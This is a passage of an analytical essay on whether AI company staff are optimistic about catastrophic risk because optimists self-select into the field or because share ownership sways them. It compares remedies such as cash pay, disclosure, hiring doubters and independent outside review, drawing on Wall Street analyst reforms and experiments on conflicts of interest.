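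Because the same people answered twice, differences in who attended can't explain the rise of 6.4 points, though they can explain why the audience started so high. The study had no comparison group, so the rise could have several causes. Some people may have wanted to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the study's two authors. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if unconvinced listeners tended to leave early, the true effect was smaller.

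Of the 35 people whose answers changed, 29 raised their estimates. Those who had heard only a little about the subject went up by 12 points on average, compared with 3 points for those who had heard a great deal. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The groups had started with similar estimates, which suggests that attendees were worried more because the event attracted worried people than because of what they had already read. However, people who had read the arguments and dismissed them probably didn't attend.

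Persuasion was much weaker in a longer exercise with more committed participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, debated for eight weeks in 2023. The median concerned participant's estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the median sceptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many of those who changed their estimates did not credit the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who became less worried, for example, attributed this to politicians and the public paying more attention to the danger.

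Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments does not explain the disagreement. They differed in how much they trusted theoretical arguments with many steps, and in whether they expected the world to change slowly. If people choose careers partly because of such general attitudes, the effect of self-selection on builders' and critics' views could persist through months of debate. However, the organisers had recruited people who strongly disagreed, and people with weaker opinions might have changed their views more.

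### Selection among arguments

Selection can also affect which arguments exist. In January 2023, the forecaster Nuño Sempere argued that a small, intelligent community had spent years developing the case that AI is dangerous, and that no community had put as much effort into the case against. People who find the idea absurd leave to do something else, so their objections stay crude. Anyone who compares the two sides will then find the worried side better prepared, whether or not it is right. A colleague he quotes compares this to Christian apologetics, which employs far more people than arguing against Christianity does.

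He adds that worried researchers can often answer each newcomer's objection individually, but nobody weighs the objections together. Suppose ten sceptics each raise a different objection that, fairly judged, should cut the odds of catastrophe by a fifth. None of them would win a debate against someone who thinks the risk is 50%. But if the objections are independent, together they multiply the odds by 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, which lowers the risk from 50% to about 10%.

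Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares is president, replied to Sempere that he thought this kind of selection was real but minor. He wrote that an imbalance of effort matters much less when people are looking for the thousandth argument than when they are looking for the tenth. Machine-learning researchers also greatly outnumber people who work on the danger, and have their own reasons to argue that their field is safe.

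He denied that MIRI had a financial motive for pessimism. It began as an attempt to build advanced AI as quickly as possible, and its first big donor, the investor Peter Thiel, withdrew after deciding that it had become too gloomy. If this account is right, MIRI's original turn to pessimism went against its own interests, so pay is a poor explanation for it. The account is weaker evidence about the motives of people who joined later, when MIRI was already known for pessimism.

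Bensinger also pointed to a list he had published of reasons to worry less. Another reader replied that one list hardly balances a large body of warnings. Bensinger objected that anyone who thinks the danger is high will write more about it, so counting articles can't distinguish a biased writer from a correct one. Sempere answered that the bias could arise across a whole community of honest people, and that he wasn't accusing anyone of hiding evidence. He remained open to experiments, proofs and his own observations of AI.

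Sempere's claim that good objections can be slow to appear has some support. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* argues that nobody in the early 2000s should have been very confident that AI would leap suddenly to vastly superhuman ability. Several counterarguments had not yet been written, and once they were, a number of people found gradual progress more plausible. Sempere's doubts that highly capable AI would arrive soon have since become much less convincing, but his argument about selection doesn't depend on them. It applies equally to AI companies, which can pay many talented people to develop the case for building.

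One reader, a staff member at 80,000 Hours writing in a personal capacity, already made an allowance for these problems. They found the worried experts persuasive but chose to "defer at a discount", and ended up near 5%. They noticed that a known discount rewards exaggeration. If listeners halve every estimate from critics, a critic who wants them to believe 20% has to say 40%. Builders have the opposite incentive, since one who wants listeners to believe 4% has to say 2% if they double every builder's estimate. Another reader doubted that anyone was exaggerating for this reason, but announcing a fixed discount gives both sides a motive to start.

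## Why do the two explanations call for different remedies?

The most a listener can do is give less weight to what builders say, but a company's board or a government can also change how builders earn their money or who takes part in their decisions. Which change would help depends on where the optimism came from.

Suppose the staff of two AI companies put the risk of catastrophe at 2.9% on average, when the evidence supports 10%. At the self-selected company, people who put the risk above 5% never joined, as in the joining example. At the pay-influenced company, everyone put the risk at 10% when they joined, and owning shares has since lowered their log-odds by 1.33. If both companies replace all their staff's shares with cash of equal value, Mayraz's theory predicts that the average at the pay-influenced company will return to 10%. The average at the self-selected company will stay at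 2.9%.

### Removing the financial stake

Paying staff in cash instead of shares could still slowly change a company whose staff are self-selected, through hiring, because shares appeal most to people who are confident about the company's commercial future. But the company would still attract just as many people who think AI is safe.

Taking shares away without replacing them is riskier, because a remedy meant to stop pay from influencing beliefs can drive out the doubters who stayed for the money. In the earlier calculation on pay levels, cutting the extra pay from $100,000 to $60,000 lowers the average estimate from 2.9% to 1.9%.

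Letting employees sell their shares has a similar weakness. If sales are voluntary, employees with doubts about the company will sell and the most confident will keep their shares. Compulsory sales avoid this, but the proceeds make it easier for worried employees to resign.

A company could instead exclude people with a stake from particular decisions, such as whether a new system is safe to release. This would help at the pay-influenced company, where an employee without shares would still put the risk at 10%, but not at the self-selected company, where she would have joined for the same reasons as everyone else and would be just as optimistic. Nearly all employees of an AI company own shares, though, so the rule would usually exclude the people who know a system best.

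### What happened when banks changed analysts' pay

The closest test of such remedies took place on Wall Street. In April 2003, ten large investment banks settled charges that their bankers had pressured stock analysts to praise clients' shares, and two more banks settled in 2004. *Securities Research* (2012), by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, sets out the terms. The banks paid more than $1.4 billion in total, could no longer link analysts' pay to investment banking revenue, and had to physically separate analysts from bankers. Bankers could also no longer help decide which companies analysts covered, which matters because analysts tend to drop companies they dislike.

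*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) compared recommendations before and after the settlement and related rules. Optimistic recommendations became rarer, and analysts whose bank did business with a company were no longer more likely to make them. But those analysts were still reluctant to publish pessimistic ones. Recommendations also became less informative overall, possibly in part because many firms had switched from five ratings to three, which can express fewer differences.

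The overall fall in optimism is weak evidence that the settlement worked. A study that GAO reviewed found that "buy" recommendations had once outnumbered "sell" recommendations by 35 to 1, and the ratio fell to 3 to 1 between mid-2000 and June 2003. Most of that period came before the settlement, and share prices were collapsing. Comparing analysts with and without conflicts of interest is more reliable, because the crash affected both groups.

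Larocque (2017), in *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*, describes a study that made this comparison for 1998 to 2009. For each recommendation, she and her colleagues calculated

analyst's recommendation − median recommendation of all analysts covering the same share.

Before the settlement, analysts were too favourable to their own banks' clients. Afterwards, this bias fell by as much as 81% at the 12 banks that had settled. It remained strong at other banks, even though new industry-wide rules restricted bankers' influence there too. Larocque and her colleagues think the punished banks came to expect higher costs from biased research.

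That explanation fits deliberate flattery better than sincere error. An analyst who knows he is exaggerating can stop when the penalty rises, but one who believes his forecast may not see anything to correct. The settlement is therefore evidence about pay's influence, though perhaps more on what people say than on what they believe.

Selection may have played a part too. At the punished banks, analysts hired before the settlement remained biased, while their replacements showed no bias. If incentives alone had determined analysts' views, the earlier hires should have lost their bias too. Either they kept habits they had formed under the old system, or the banks had once preferred to hire people who liked their clients. An AI company that replaced shares with cash might likewise have to wait years for staff turnover to remove the remaining bias.

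Investment banks lost some of their most useful analysts after the reforms. The Rotman School of Management at the University of Toronto reports that the departure rate of star analysts at these banks rose from 5.1% to 11.8%, with no change at other firms. *Regulations and Brain Drain* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2019) found that the stars who left had given investors more useful information than the analysts who stayed. According to a summary of the research for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, top analysts by 2008 earned about a quarter of what they had at the peak in 2000, though the end of the share boom presumably accounts for some of that fall. Even so, the banks lost some expertise as they reduced bias, and an AI company that cut pay could lose its best safety researchers in the same way.

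### Disclosing the stake

Disclosure is cheaper, since builders keep their shares and only tell people about them. But Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can make advice worse. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes two experiments in detail.

In the first, 147 students played advisers or estimators. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested values to estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators always earned more for accuracy. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high. The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers rewarded for accuracy suggested $16.48, and those rewarded for high guesses suggested $20.16. When a note disclosed the incentive for high guesses to estimators, those advisers' suggestions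 rose to $24.16.

Because people tended to undervalue the coins, inflated advice sometimes helped by accident. The second experiment avoided this by asking 261 people about the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which people judged more accurately:

| Advisers' incentive | Average suggestion | Advisers' private estimate | Estimators' average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, not disclosed | $204,331 | $202,978 | $202,529 |
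| High guesses, not disclosed | $236,138 | $203,205 | $221,209 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $255,394 | $203,939 | $229,605 |

Disclosing the conflict of interest made estimators discount the advice by about $14,000 more, but advisers raised their suggestions by about $19,000. Estimators earned over a third less per house than when the conflict was not disclosed. Cain suggests that advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and that they felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

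Advisers also earned a bonus for accurate private estimates, and these hardly differed between the groups. Disclosure changed what advisers said but not what they believed. The experiments are therefore relevant to the gap between what builders say and what they believe, but we can learn little from them about sincere optimism, whether it comes from self-selection or pay.

Experiments that favour disclosure have a different limitation. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) points out that advisers in those studies often gave answers they knew to be false, and that feedback or automatic penalties exposed them. Disclosure works much less well when advisers may sincerely believe their own biased advice. It could therefore restrain an AI company's claims about sales, which customers and auditors can check, but do little to restrain its claims about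 the distant risks of AI.

The audience's experience matters as well. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, found from share prices and trading volumes that the market recognised analysts' conflicts and properly discounted their opinions, even during the boom of the late 1990s. Legislators who hear an AI executive testify have much less practice at this than professional investors do.

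Disclosure helps more when people can refuse the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) asked advisers to help others estimate the number of filled dots in a grid. When every adviser had an incentive to inflate the estimate, disclosure raised the average exaggeration from 29 dots to 92. In the next experiment, advisers could choose an incentive to be accurate instead. The incentive to inflate was chosen by 63% of advisers who didn't have to disclose their choice and 33% of those who did. Disclosure lowered the average exaggeration from 62 dots to 8.

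An AI company could copy this by letting its safety evaluators choose between shares and cash, then publishing their choices. But refusing a possible $10 is much easier than refusing shares worth millions. Some evaluators might also choose cash because they doubted the company's prospects, so the choice would reflect people's optimism about capabilities as well as their scruples.

If AI builders are optimistic because optimists choose the field, disclosing financial interests can mislead readers. It can make a sincere optimist who has sold all her shares look impartial and a worried colleague with a large holding look suspect.

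### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

Babcock and colleagues found a remedy that acts on beliefs directly. Before negotiating, some pairs of students in their mock lawsuit read a short warning that people often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and each of these students then wrote down the weaknesses in theirs.

| Result | No list | With a list |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's guess of the award minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
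| Pairs who failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal fees | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The remaining difference between the two sides' guesses was small enough to be due to chance. Only 49 pairs took part, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the improvement is large. Just telling people about the bias had not worked in earlier experiments, because they expected it in their opponents but not in themselves.

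The plaintiffs were chosen at random, so this result is evidence about beliefs that come from having a stake or a side to defend. The students had apparently neglected evidence they could easily find once someone asked for it. Self-selected optimists may not have neglected any evidence, since an honest estimate of the risk can happen to be low. Asking them for contrary evidence might therefore not change their views much. The eight-week debate between AI sceptics and people worried about AI supports this doubt, since neither side moved far.

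Listing weaknesses might still reduce overconfidence in people who have no stake. Babcock and colleagues cite a 1980 experiment in which writing down counterarguments made people's confidence more realistic. Trying this costs a company almost nothing. The students' lists stayed private, so they had no reason to leave out the worst weaknesses. Engineers might be less frank if managers or regulators could read their lists.

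### Hiring doubters

Hiring people who would not otherwise have joined directly counteracts self-selection. In the joining example, people who turn down jobs put the risk at 14% on average. If the self-selected company fills a third of its posts with them, its average estimate, calculated in log-odds, rises from 2.9% to 5.0%.

The same policy fails at the pay-influenced company if the newcomers receive shares. A sceptic who arrives at 14% drifts to about 4% once she has her full stake, and the company's average rises only to 3.2%. If shares are the only influence, paying her in cash would keep her at 14%.

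The two explanations also have opposite implications for her pay. Doubters usually want more money for work they think is dangerous, so a company trying to correct for self-selection should offer more. To keep pay from influencing her beliefs, however, the company should keep her financial stake in its success small. A high fixed salary is a compromise, though she would still lose it if she resigned.

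Keeping doubters may be harder than hiring them. If a company hires sceptics and then ignores them, they will probably be the first to leave. They have more reason to stay if the company needs their consent to act. Requiring their consent is also a remedy for the unilateralist's curse, since the most optimistic person can no longer act alone.

### Correcting forecasts by past errors

A board can also correct forecasts without asking why they are wrong. Todd found that company leaders have tended to expect progress too soon. A board that kept a record of its own company's forecasts might therefore decide to double every deadline. This correction works equally well for optimists who chose the company and for employees whose shares made them hopeful.

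The correction should be based on the company's own forecasting record, not on what most experts think. Experts have recently underestimated AI's progress, so shifting company forecasts all the way to the experts' would have made many of them less accurate.

A correction based on employees' past errors can become inaccurate when circumstances change. If their stake has doubled since they made those errors, Mayraz's theory implies that the correction should now be about twice as large. A change in hiring could make the correction too large or too small. Employees who know about it may also exaggerate to offset it, as the advisers in Cain's experiments seem to have done. And no company has a record of past AI catastrophes that it could use to correct its estimates of future ones.

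### The remedies compared

| Remedy | If selection is the cause | If pay is the cause | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash instead of shares | Little change at first | Should work, perhaps slowly | Lower total pay drives out doubters |
| Selling shares | No change | Should work | Worried staff can afford to leave |
| Excluding people with a stake | Remaining staff are just as optimistic | Should work | Loses the best-informed people |
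| Disclosure | Makes unpaid optimists look impartial | May increase exaggeration | Listeners discount too little |
| Listing weaknesses | Probably a small effect | Worked in a mock lawsuit | Staff may hide real problems |
| Hiring doubters | Works if they stay and have a say | Shares may change their minds | They may want higher pay |
| Requiring doubters' consent | Stops optimists acting alone | Works if the doubters have no stake | Can block safe projects |
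| Correcting by past errors | Works while hiring is stable | Works while stakes are stable | Needs a record of results |
| Independent outside review | Works if reviewers are not self-selected | Works if the company does not pay them | Less inside knowledge, more delay |

### When nobody knows the mix

Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes at any AI company, so the safest remedies are those that address both. Outside review can do this, but only if the reviewers don't depend on the company for money and are chosen in a way that favors neither optimists nor pessimists.

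Suppose that everyone agrees a company should release a system only if the risk of catastrophe is below 5%. Nine qualified outsiders judge it separately, and their estimates vary as in the joining example. The table gives the chance that different groups approve the release:

| Who decides | Warranted risk of 3% | Warranted risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of the company's staff | 100% | 100% |
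| People who refused to work there because of the risk | 0% | 0% |
| Nine outsiders, who must all agree | 4% | Almost 0% |
| A majority of nine outsiders | 90% | 3% |
| A majority of nine less informed outsiders | 81% | 11% |

The first row holds for both companies. Everyone at the self-selected company puts the risk below 5%. When the warranted risk is 10%, so do about 72% of staff at the pay-influenced company. People who refused to join are no better judges, because they would block the release even when it was safe enough. Requiring all nine outsiders to agree has nearly the same effect, because the most worried of them decides.

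A majority vote among outsiders does much better. Real panels would be less reliable than the table suggests, since reviewers read the same research and may share mistakes. Choosing reviewers by lot from a list of qualified people would limit self-selection, provided that few decline. They could receive a fixed fee from a fund that all the AI companies pay into. Anyone who hopes to work at one of those companies still has a stake, so reviewers might also have to agree not to take a job there for several years.

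Some evidence suggests that independent advice helps. Robertson (2011), in the *Emory Law Journal*, concluded that having an unbiased adviser mattered more than anything else to how well laypeople performed. But they were poor judges of when they needed one, so he doubted that the market would supply enough unbiased advice and suggested compulsory or subsidised second opinions. The Wall Street settlement included such a rule, requiring the banks to provide their customers with independent research. For most of the banks, this obligation ended in July 2009.

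Robertson also suggests hiding from experts which side they are working for. A reviewer could test systems from several AI companies without knowing which company built each one. This should keep loyalty to a particular company from affecting her review, whether that loyalty came from selection or pay, as long as she doesn't recognise the systems by their style. It would not correct optimism about AI in general.

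### What outside judgment costs

Outsiders know less, so their estimates may vary more. If they vary one and a half times as much as in the joining example, outsiders wrongly approve a dangerous release 11% of the time instead of 3% (last row of the table), and they also block more acceptable releases. Buck's estimate of what a company's secrets are worth suggests that this disadvantage is moderate, at least for a well-connected researcher.

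Companies could reduce the handicap by giving reviewers confidential access to systems and staff. The reviewers would then depend on employees to tell them where to look, and an optimistic employee may sincerely see nothing worth mentioning. Asking her to list the weaknesses of her own safety case first would give the reviewers a better starting point.

Review also takes time, and if only one company waits for it, that company may lose customers to its rivals. This is a reason to require the same review of every company. Even then, a panel that judges only public releases would miss dangers that arise earlier, when a company uses a new system internally.

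### Is some optimism useful?

Removing all optimism from AI companies could be a mistake, because people with realistic expectations may not attempt projects that benefit everyone else. Suppose an invention costs $1 million to develop and has a 10% chance of success. Success would bring the inventor $5 million and the rest of society $25 million. A realist expects $0.5 million, so she doesn't try. An optimist who puts the chance at 25% expects $1.25 million and goes ahead. Society as a whole gains 0.1 × 30 − 1 = $2 million on average from his overestimate.

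Confidence can also help once the work has begun, by making founders more persuasive and readier to persist after failures.

The argument fails when a project can do serious harm to others. If the same invention also has a 5% chance of causing $100 million of damage to other people, society loses $3 million on average. The optimist still goes ahead, because he doesn't bear the damage. For AI, this is a reason to tolerate optimism about capabilities among the people who design and sell the systems, but to give the final judgment on safety to others.

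That division cannot be complete, because engineers make many small decisions about training and testing long before a panel sees the result, and nobody could send them all to outside reviewers.
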